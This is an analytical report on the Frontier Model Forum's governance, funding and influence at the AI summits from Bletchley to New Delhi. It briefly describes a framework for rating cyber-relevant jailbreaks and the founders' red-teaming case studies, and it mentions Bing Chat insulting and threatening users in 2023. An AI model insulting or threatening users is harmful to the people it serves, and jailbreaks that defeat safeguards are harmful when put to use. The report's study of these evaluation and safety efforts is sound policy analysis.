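# The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund at the International AI Summits

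## The AI summits and the ways companies can influence them

National governments have hosted international summits on artificial intelligence since 2023, first at Bletchley Park in Britain, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers, heads of government and the companies that build the most capable AI systems attend. Four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded a non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum a few months before the first summit. They announced a research grant fund, the AI Safety Fund, a week before that summit. Each company also continued to deal with governments on its own. Judging how much the Forum added to what its members could have achieved alone first requires knowing what the summits are, how a company can influence them, and what would count as evidence of that influence.

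### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for people following the first summit, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that are useful for many different kinds of work and at least as capable as the best models of the day. A general-purpose model can write code, translate a letter and answer questions about chemistry, while narrow AI does a single task or a small set of them. The definition is relative, with no fixed test score or amount of computing power, so the frontier moves with every major release, and a frontier model from 2023 is far behind it by 2026.

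The definition of frontier AI also differs between documents. The governments at Bletchley included certain narrow systems that could cause harm, as well as general-purpose ones. The companies' joint pledge in Seoul, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only general-purpose "models or systems".

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. For example, a developer might set a capability threshold at the point where a model gives real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model against that threshold and releases those that fall below it as planned. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security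 around the files that contain it. If those safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, the developer holds the model back.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help users cause serious harm. Most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. Under a voluntary framework, the company picks the thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. Anyone who influences what the industry expects a good framework to contain therefore also influences how companies restrain themselves.

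### Four summits

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. British officials limited its official scope to two kinds of risk, misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other international and domestic processes. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit's main text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to continue cooperating.

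South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with a virtual session for the leaders. The summit's aims had widened to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the European Union signed the main text, the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither text, but one Chinese company was among the 16 that pledged on the first day, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish safety frameworks.

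France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards innovation and investment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories were 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

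India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, with delegates from over 100 countries. The stated goal was to shift discussion towards "demonstrable impact", which in practice meant panels on bringing AI into farming, finance and health care. The think tank IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the New Delhi Declaration largely aspirational and found no reference to frontier AI in it. At the summit, AI developers also made new voluntary commitments on sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages.

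None of these texts is legally binding. At Bletchley, governments affirmed, resolved and encouraged, but took on no duty that a court could enforce. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), which records EU member states' approval of the Paris statement, classes the statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The companies' Seoul pledge includes the word "voluntary" in its opening lines. Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. A company that gets its wording into a summit text therefore gains no legal right or exemption, but it may gain a shared vocabulary and a set of expectations that governments can later turn into law or drop.

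Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, announced the dates in July 2026, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In *Parldigi direkt*, a column of 25 November, the Swiss MP Gerhard Andrey (2026) still expected the summit in June. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It also promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes.

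### Three routes

The simplest way for a company to influence a summit is through the individual channel, where it deals with a government in its own name through its executives, lobbyists or published policies. In New Delhi, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI had first suggested in mid-2023.

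The collective channel is a standing body, such as the Forum, that speaks or works for several companies. When the Seoul commitments came out, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, welcomed them and said the Forum looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice". Such a body can pool money and give a government one answer instead of four, but it can usually say only what all its members will accept. A member that finds the joint position too weak or too strong can still contact the government directly.

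In a host-brokered commitment, the host government negotiates a voluntary pledge and each company signs in its own name. For example, Britain and South Korea "secured" the Seoul commitments from 16 companies, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Formally, the host takes the initiative, but a press release is not a good source on how far the companies bargained over the wording before they signed.

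Some cases do not fit a single channel. Shortly before Bletchley, seven developers published their safety policies. This was the individual channel, since each company wrote its own policy and there was no common text to sign. But the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that ministers had encouraged them to publish, and the policies responded to a British paper on good practice. Companies can also use more than one channel at once. In Seoul, the press release that carried Meserole's welcome on behalf of the Forum also carried separate comments from executives of its four founders, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

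### Four tests of influence

"Influence" covers several different things, and a company can have one without the others.

Access concerns who was in the room. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists those present at a session on testing new models on the second day at Bletchley: leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and industry leaders from companies including all four of the Forum's founders. Hosts often publish such lists, so access is the easiest thing to check. It is also weak evidence of influence, because a company can be given a chance to speak without anyone acting on what it says. Losing access may be stronger evidence. In Paris, the participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels, away from the summit.

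Agenda concerns whose topics and words the host used. British officials wrote that their definition of frontier AI built on existing ones from "various civil society and corporate actors", so some company language did reach the host before Bletchley, although they did not say whose. New Delhi points the other way. Executives there talked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, arriving within a few years, and the official outputs contained nothing to match. They had access in plenty and, on this subject, little hold on the agenda. (Unless a milder agenda suited their companies well enough, which the outputs alone cannot settle.)

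Companies can influence the text of summit documents by getting their proposals into it. Showing that they did requires a dated proposal and a later passage that matches it. Much of the New Delhi Declaration can't serve as evidence of company influence, since IAPS traced its language to past United Nations resolutions. The verbs also matter, because diplomats grade them by how much support they express. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders "welcome" their own statement of intent on safety science but only "note" the companies' commitments, which is about the lowest level of recognition available.

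Because the summit texts are not binding, the most important test of influence is probably follow-through, meaning who shaped what people did afterwards. At Bletchley the companies agreed that their next models should undergo "appropriate" independent testing, and somebody then had to decide what was appropriate. A company or an industry body can shape that decision by writing the methods and guidance that others adopt. It can also shape the outcome by delaying or doing nothing, which no declaration records. Four major developers had agreed to give pre-release access to their models to Britain's new AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024.

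### The counterfactual problem

Each of these tests can show that a result matches what an industry body wanted, but it is much harder to show that the body caused the result.

In a hypothetical case, a government is preparing a summit, and in March an industry body with three member companies publishes a paper proposing that AI developers tell one another about serious accidents within a week. In June the summit declaration contains the same proposal, including the one-week deadline. By the text test, the body has succeeded. The paper may have changed the minister's mind. But officials may have drafted the clause in January because the minister already wanted it, and the body may have learned of this and proposed something it knew would pass. Or each company's lobbyist may have asked for the clause in February, in which case it would have been included even without the paper. The declaration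 would read the same in all three cases. The body's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

If the three lobbyists asked for the same thing in February, their companies may have agreed on it at one of the body's meetings. Crediting the result to the companies' individual lobbying would then overlook the body's work. An industry body's greatest success may also be persuading officials to strike a clause from a draft, which the final text would not show.

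The same difficulty applies to the charge of regulatory capture, which means policy that an industry has bent to its own benefit and against the public interest. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, reports that British officials "engaged extensively with frontier AI companies" before Bletchley. It also records a warning from the consultations that Britain could become a place of regulatory capture favouring larger organisations. Both points are relevant, but neither shows that a company obtained anything. Officials may adopt a policy that suits large companies because those companies asked for it, or for their own reasons.

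Companies' accounts of themselves also need checking. In its statement for the Paris summit, OpenAI described itself as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement among countries and the European Union. This is most likely loose drafting, but it overstates the company's part in a government text.

Some evidence helps separate the possibilities. Dated drafts show whether officials had an idea before the industry body proposed it. If members openly asked a government for different things and it adopted the body's compromise, their separate requests cannot fully explain the result. The clearest cases are those in which no member could have acted alone. For example, none of the four founders could have set up an exchange of confidential safety information among rivals by itself, whereas any of them could have sent the British government its own definition of a frontier model.

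## The Frontier Model Forum: founding, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Days earlier, the four companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The founders' press release (Anthropic, 2023) gave the Forum four aims: to advance research on AI safety, identify good practice in building and releasing frontier models, share knowledge about the risks with governments, academics and civil society, and support work on large social problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

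The founders planned to begin with a public library of technical tests for frontier models. They also promised a charter, an executive board and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. They offered to support existing international work on AI at the G7, the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. The release did not mention the summit that Britain would host about three months later.

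The Forum later dropped its fourth aim. As of September 2026, its *Our mission* page listed only good practice and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing. The Forum now concentrates on risks to public safety, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyber attacks.

The Forum's founders first defined frontier models as large models, useful for many different kinds of work, that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a released model is one of the existing ones. Yet the founders opened membership only to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models.

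The Forum later fixed this by defining a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on tests for dangerous capabilities. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to beat the best models already in wide use in December 2025, but it can trail models that came out in between. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to let in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

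### The missing advisory board

The founders also promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds to help guide the Forum's strategy. This board was the only standing role for outsiders in the plan, which left the rest of the governance to the companies.

They repeated the promise three months later in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, again for "the coming months". Another page of the website, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, still had the same wording in May 2024. By September 2024 the plan was for a "global advisory board" of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere, which an older version of Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still described in the future tense. The Forum's annual report for 2024–25 introduces a board of company representatives but no advisory board. By September 2026 the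 promise was gone from the governance page as well. None of these documents names an adviser or explains why the Forum dropped the idea, and it almost certainly never appointed the board.

Outsiders do take part below board level. For example, the Forum invites external biosafety experts to a working group on biological risks. But experts who comment on a threat model have much less power than a board that can ask why the Forum works on one subject and not another.

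### Legal form and lobbying

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with an address in Palo Alto, California. It is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations, chambers of commerce and other bodies that promote the common interests of a line of business. Unlike charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3) and may do only a limited amount of lobbying, a 501(c)(6) organisation may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its members' common business interests. The companies therefore chose a form that would let the Forum lobby freely, though many technical and professional associations with the same status do little lobbying.

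The Forum has said since at least September 2024 that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, is broadly consistent with that. In the copy on Siviq, a website that reproduces the tax data of American non-profits, the Forum answered yes when asked whether its only lobbying expenses were in-house ones of $2,000 or less. That answer is compatible with spending nothing and rules out a sizeable campaign that year. It is weaker evidence about what the Forum told British or Korean officials, since US lobbying rules mainly concern American officials.

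Lobbying also has a narrower meaning in American law than in ordinary speech. The main federal disclosure law does not count testimony to a congressional committee or written answers to an agency's public request for comments as lobbying. The Forum has given both, so it can truthfully deny that it lobbies while telling officials, in detail and on the record, what it thinks they should do.

If the Forum's statement is accurate, it limits how much influence the Forum could plausibly have. When a clause in a law or summit text suits Microsoft or Anthropic, the companies' own lobbyists are the more likely cause. The Forum becomes a plausible cause when officials adopt a definition, testing method or capability threshold that it published first.

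### Who controls it

Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director, according to the tax return. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto, OpenAI's Anna Makanju, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton and Google's Nicklas Lundblad held the four company seats in the first year, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark left the board in October 2023. Each worked an average of one hour a week.

The return lists four of the five voting board members as "independent", but all four worked for companies that financed the Forum. On this form, "independent" means roughly that a director takes no pay from the organisation and has no business dealings with it. The fifth member was apparently the Forum's executive director, the only person on the list whom the Forum paid.

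By the time of Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the board had six company seats:

| Company | Board member | Job title at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
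| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, four of the six (Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker) work in policy or public affairs. Crampton's role is closer to internal oversight, and Foster's is unclear from her title. None of the six has a safety researcher's title.

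This is normal for an industry association, since policy departments usually handle relations with outside bodies. But it makes influence harder to trace, because people whose job is to present one company's views to governments also oversee the body that works for all the member companies. If Google and the Forum make the same proposal to a government, the idea may have started with either, and the same executive may have contributed to both versions.

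The companies chose a policy expert to run the Forum too, naming Chris Meserole as its first executive director on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit opened. He had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), published that December, described him as still putting a team together. He made his first hire in March 2024. During the first summit, the Forum therefore had one employee, who had been in the job for a few weeks at most, and a board whose members together gave it a few hours a week.

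### Budget and staff

Member companies fund the Forum. In its first year, it received exactly $2 million in membership dues and $1,096 in other revenue. The annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025.

The Forum's membership page doesn't list a price, but these totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000. At that rate, the four founders would pay $2 million in total, and the six members after Amazon and Meta joined would pay $3 million. The tax return also shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which could be one company's unpaid fee. This works only if the annual report's fiscal 2024 is the year ending June 2024, which is labeled fiscal 2023 on the tax return. If this guess is right, Anthropic paid as much as Google for the same single seat, and no company gained extra influence by paying more.

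The Forum spent about $1.03 million in its first year, just over half of its revenue. About $402,000 went on pay and benefits, $202,000 on lawyers, $165,000 on advertising and $74,000 on travel. Conferences and meetings cost less than $4,000, which is little for a body meant to bring people together, though the members may have hosted meetings at their own expense. The Forum had no independent audit of its accounts that year and no written whistleblower policy, which is not very surprising for an organisation with one or two staff.

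The annual report divides spending by purpose:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

"Programmes" covers the publications and working groups. "Development", going by the tax return, is mainly work on membership. Administration's share falls, as one would expect when a new organisation finishes paying its set-up costs.

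The tax return lists one employee for the calendar year 2023. The annual report gives no staff number, but $3 million a year pays for a small team at most. Such a team can organise meetings, draft papers and keep six companies in contact, but it can't run its own large programme of tests on frontier models. Much of the technical knowledge in its papers therefore has to come from the members' specialists. The founders intended this from the start, and their press release describes a body that draws on the expertise of its member companies.

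### Members and outsiders

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Both had made the White House commitments in July 2023. The Forum required them to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development process. This was looser than the founders' original wording because a company could now join while still developing its first frontier model.

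The safety criteria, however, became more specific. By June 2025, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It also had to give evidence that it had a safety review process that could delay or suspend a model's release, and that it supported outside research and testing. It had to take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. The conditions did not require a company to have ever delayed or suspended a release.

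The Forum seems to have had six members since May 2024. The news items on the Forum's *Publications* page, which run to February 2026, mention no later arrivals or departures. When the Forum released a new framework in late 2026, executives from five members supplied comments. Nobody from Meta did, but that is poor evidence that Meta has left.

All six members are American. Ten of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments never joined, among them Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Inflection, the only other company in the original White House group, did not join either. The Forum does not publish a list of applicants, so it is unclear whether any of these companies applied and were rejected, or saw no reason to pay. A government that deals with the Forum hears from most of the largest American developers but no other companies, which limits how far the Forum can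 speak for the industry at a summit that Chinese, French, Korean and Indian companies also attend.

### A lobby or a technical body

In the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, published on the day of the launch, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation whose founders wanted to help craft AI regulation. In the headline, the magazine said the Forum "may be the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told the magazine that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He assumes that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist.

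A fair amount of evidence supports this view. The Forum is legally a trade association, its members provide nearly all its money, and policy executives hold most of the company seats on its board. The advisory board, the one feature that might have reduced the companies' control, was never set up.

The Forum's published work fits it less well. By September 2026 the Forum had put out 18 short issue briefs, five longer technical reports and a research update, mostly on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, how to secure them and what a safety framework should contain. Only six items on its publications list are addressed to a government or legislature. Five are written comments, and the sixth is an appearance before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives at a June 2026 hearing on AI security. Four of the comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology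 (NIST), the US standards agency, or to the AI institute within it. The fifth was about the White House's AI Action Plan. None was a submission on a particular bill, and none went to the government of a summit host.

The companies also don't need the Forum for ordinary lobbying, which they do in their own names. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Together, these two members spent almost as much in three months as the whole Forum took in during fiscal 2025. Meta and the other large technology companies spent more than either of them.

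The Forum describes itself as a non-profit dedicated to the safety and security of frontier AI. One example of this work deals with jailbreaks, which are reproducible tricks that get a model to give answers its safeguards are supposed to block. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in late 2026, sets out a method for rating the jailbreaks that matter for cyber attacks. An assessor scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, then combines the scores into a tier. Jailbreaks that reliably unlock help with a serious attack should rank above those that produce answers of little practical use, so that companies know what to fix first.

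That work is useful, and a company rating only its own jailbreaks on its own scale could not have produced comparable ratings across the industry. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

Other parts of the record count against the technical reading. The public library of tests, which was supposed to be an early priority, does not appear among the Forum's publications, although the Fund's grantees have built such tests. The Forum also picks subjects in which its members have a commercial stake. In February 2026 it published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Distillation can be a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also lets competitors catch up cheaply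 with the companies that fund the Forum.

The Forum looks like a small technical body controlled by its members' policy departments. It produces the technical papers that the companies choose. Calling it a lobby misdescribes its work, but the suspicion behind the word is reasonable, as Fagan's own argument suggests. He pointed out that regulators know less about AI models than the people who build them, and will have to rely on the industry's expertise when they write rules. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but also to use it, and he held them, not the companies, responsible for preventing undue influence.

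An organisation that supplies such expertise can affect policy without lobbying in the legal sense. In February 2024, the Forum joined a group that NIST had convened to develop methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems, as it announced in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. If the Forum's wording ends up in one of the group's standards, and a legislature later requires companies to meet that standard, the Forum will have helped to write the law.

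## Bletchley Park, November 2023

In the ten days around the first summit, the Forum made one announcement and had one place on the guest list. Its founding companies did much more in their own names, publishing safety policies, sending their most senior executives and joining an agreement on government testing.

| Date (2023) | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | The Forum | Named its first director, announced the Fund and released a paper on red teaming |
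| 26 October | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister | Announced an AI safety institute |
| 27 October | Leading AI companies | Published their own safety policies |
| 30 October | More than 100 civil society groups and experts | Criticised the summit in an open letter |
| 31 October | UK government | Updated its list of attending organisations |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed the Bletchley Declaration |
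| 2 November | Ten countries, the EU and nine companies | Backed a plan for testing new models |

### The Forum's announcement

In their joint announcement, reproduced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the four founders named Chris Meserole as director and launched the Fund with more than $10 million. They also said they were developing a process for AI developers to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in their models. They linked the Fund to a pledge they had made at the White House in July to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. They did not mention the British summit, although it was a week away.

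Hurst, in *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium*, placed the news in the lead-up to the Bletchley summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) listed Meserole's appointment, along with a White House executive order on AI, among the actions it said the summit had spurred. If that is right, the summit influenced the Forum by giving four rival companies a deadline for hiring a director and agreeing on a fund. It is hard to see how the Forum could have influenced the summit, because the UK government had already published the summit's objectives on 4 September and its programme on 16 October.

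Red teaming, a term from cyber security, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), the paper released with the announcement, defines it for AI as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The rest of the paper is four case studies, one from each founder.

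Microsoft had more than 20 of its specialists probe GPT-4, OpenAI's model, before adding any safeguards of its own. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's first product to use the model, in weekly rounds. OpenAI gave 41 outside researchers and professionals early access to GPT-4. Google DeepMind automated its testing of an older model, Gopher. One language model wrote test questions, Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the offensive answers. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to test whether its model could help someone use biology to cause harm.

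The companies looked for different harms, used different kinds of tester and gave no comparable results. Anthropic conceded in its section that red teaming was "presently more art than science". Microsoft did not mention that Bing Chat had insulted and threatened users soon after its launch in February 2023, the best-known fact about the chatbot's safety. The definition was the only part that all four companies had to agree on. Each could have published its case study alone, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written up theirs elsewhere.

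### The attendee list and the programme

The UK government's 31 October list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil society organisations, 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral bodies and 40 industry and related organisations. The last group includes the Forum and its four founders, which have five entries because Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately. The list does not name individuals. Meserole, the Forum's only employee, is the most likely person to have attended for it, but a board member could have gone instead.

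The Forum does not seem to have had a formal speaking role. The UK government gave the opening session to its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, countries at the frontier of AI development and its own AI taskforce, according to the official programme. Eight roundtables followed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries from that day, lists as chairs ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and four people from outside government: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. British ministers chaired the three second-day roundtables summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). No AI company chaired a roundtable on either day.

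Rival technology companies also founded Finlay's organization, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. Unlike the Forum, it has charities and universities among its members, and the government listed it under civil society. It got a place at Bletchley despite its industry roots, while the Forum, with four corporate members and a director who had only just started, did not.

Whether the Forum helped draft the summit's documents is harder to check, because the published versions do not record who wrote which passage. The UK government's summary of the whole summit mentions many bodies that could take the work further, including the OECD, a United Nations advisory group and standards organisations such as the ISO and the IEEE, but it does not mention the Forum. Donelan chaired the roundtable on what developers should do, which concluded that standardised benchmarks had to come from trusted outsiders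 such as the new British and American AI safety institutes. The Forum's founders had promised in July to create a public library of tests, which would have been natural to mention in that discussion. Someone from the Forum may have spoken at a roundtable or commented privately on a draft, but the published record does not show either.

### Safety policies at a minister's request

In September, Donelan had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government's page collecting the policies, also includes one from Inflection. The same seven companies had made the White House commitments in July.

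Donelan's request covered nine areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of model files, the labelling of AI-generated material and checks on training data. The government published its own paper on good practice in these areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on the same day as the companies' policies. The paper acknowledges that many of the companies had made commitments in six of the nine areas in July, so Britain was largely asking them how they were keeping promises they had already made in Washington. Red teaming was one of these areas, and the request went out weeks before the Forum published its definition of the term.

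The first area on the list, "responsible capability scaling", was not among the six. It covers the capability thresholds at which a developer would slow or pause its work. On 19 September, Anthropic had published a "Responsible Scaling Policy" based on the same idea, and the government noted that several companies were already applying it. Anthropic's document probably helped to shape this part of the British paper, though some of the credit belongs to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also attended the summit and had been promoting the approach too. The government could have learned of the idea from either organisation without the Forum.

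Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the six companies' policies with the government's paper, which by their count recommended 42 practices. They found that the companies were not meeting the government's standard. That was a hard test, because the companies published their policies on the same day as the paper, and the government called the paper a point of reference rather than a policy they had to follow. But participants in Donelan's roundtable also agreed that the companies' policies had to develop further within months and were no substitute for government standards and regulation.

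Four of the seven companies were members of the Forum, but the Forum offered no common template. Each company answered the British request in its own format, so outsiders had to work out how the answers compared.

### Chief executives in the room

The founders also had far better personal access than the Forum. Discerning Data's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the attendees, along with Elon Musk and Adam Selipsky, the head of Amazon Web Services. PoliticsHome reported that Anthropic's chief executive was also expected. Meta planned to send Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, according to the technology news site UKTN (2023). Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and he interviewed Musk on stage after the summit.

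British officials had their own contacts with these people. Sunak's summit representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with leading AI companies in early September. According to TIME, Clifford, an entrepreneur, was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies and had helped design the government's AI taskforce. He told a parliamentary committee the week after the summit that he was about to go "back to private sector life", as the UK Parliament transcript records. With these connections, the government did not need an industry body to find out what the companies thought. The Forum also had no director when the talks began.

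### The agreement on testing

The summit's main agreement between governments and companies came out of a small session that Sunak convened on the second day. The UK government lists ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They represent nine companies, since Google owns Google DeepMind. They include all the Forum's founders, as well as Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum the following year. The session's participants did not include China, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before, or Alibaba and Tencent, which were on the summit's guest list.

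The agreement is a chair's statement, in which the British government reports what the participants "recognised", "noted" and "acknowledged". It has no signatures, and in this respect it is weaker than the commitment the host brokered in Seoul.

Under the statement, developers remain responsible for designing and carrying out safety tests. Governments accept a growing role in making sure that outsiders also test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society, but only for models "developed within their countries". On a plain reading, that left most of the testing to the United States, since most of the companies present were American. The main exceptions were Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris.

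The British documents differ on what the companies promised. In the chair's statement, no company commits to handing over a model. In the summary of the whole summit, the companies agree to support independent testing of their next models, and Britain welcomes their commitments to let its new institute test models before release. The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, makes the strongest claim, describing the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe. Sunak added that companies should not "mark their own homework".

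The differences matter because the statement sets no deadline and does not define access. A company could support government testing in principle and still spend months negotiating over what the testers would see. This may partly explain why the British institute was still waiting for access to several companies' models the following spring.

The Forum took no part in the agreement, and it is hard to see what it could have contributed, since it owns no models for a government to test. The press release quoted Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praising the new institute, but it quoted nobody from the Forum.

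### Where "frontier AI" came from

Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* cited the Bletchley summit's use of the term "frontier AI" as a sign of the industry's outsize influence. The official schedule used the term for the latest systems, echoing the name of the Frontier Model Forum. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let the industry set the agenda.

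Stilgoe was wrong about the origin of the phrase "frontier AI". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post that traces the phrase through newspaper and academic databases, found it in a March 2018 *China Daily* report on the plans of China's science minister. Chinese researchers used it in papers on medicine and finance in 2019. These writers meant advanced AI in general and did not suggest that it was unusually dangerous.

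The more alarming sense dates from 2023:

- On 6 July, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors published a paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". They defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Some of them worked at OpenAI, which also put the paper on its website, but most did not.
- On 10 July, three of the authors reworded the definition in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They wrote of capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security".
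- On 26 July, the four companies announced the Forum.
- By September, the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It explained the new name in almost exactly the words of the 10 July blog post.

The government therefore seems to have taken the term from the research institute. The Forum's name came too late to be the origin, although it may have helped the word catch on. "Industry" is partly right, since OpenAI has some claim to the paper behind the term, but it describes only a minority of the paper's authors.

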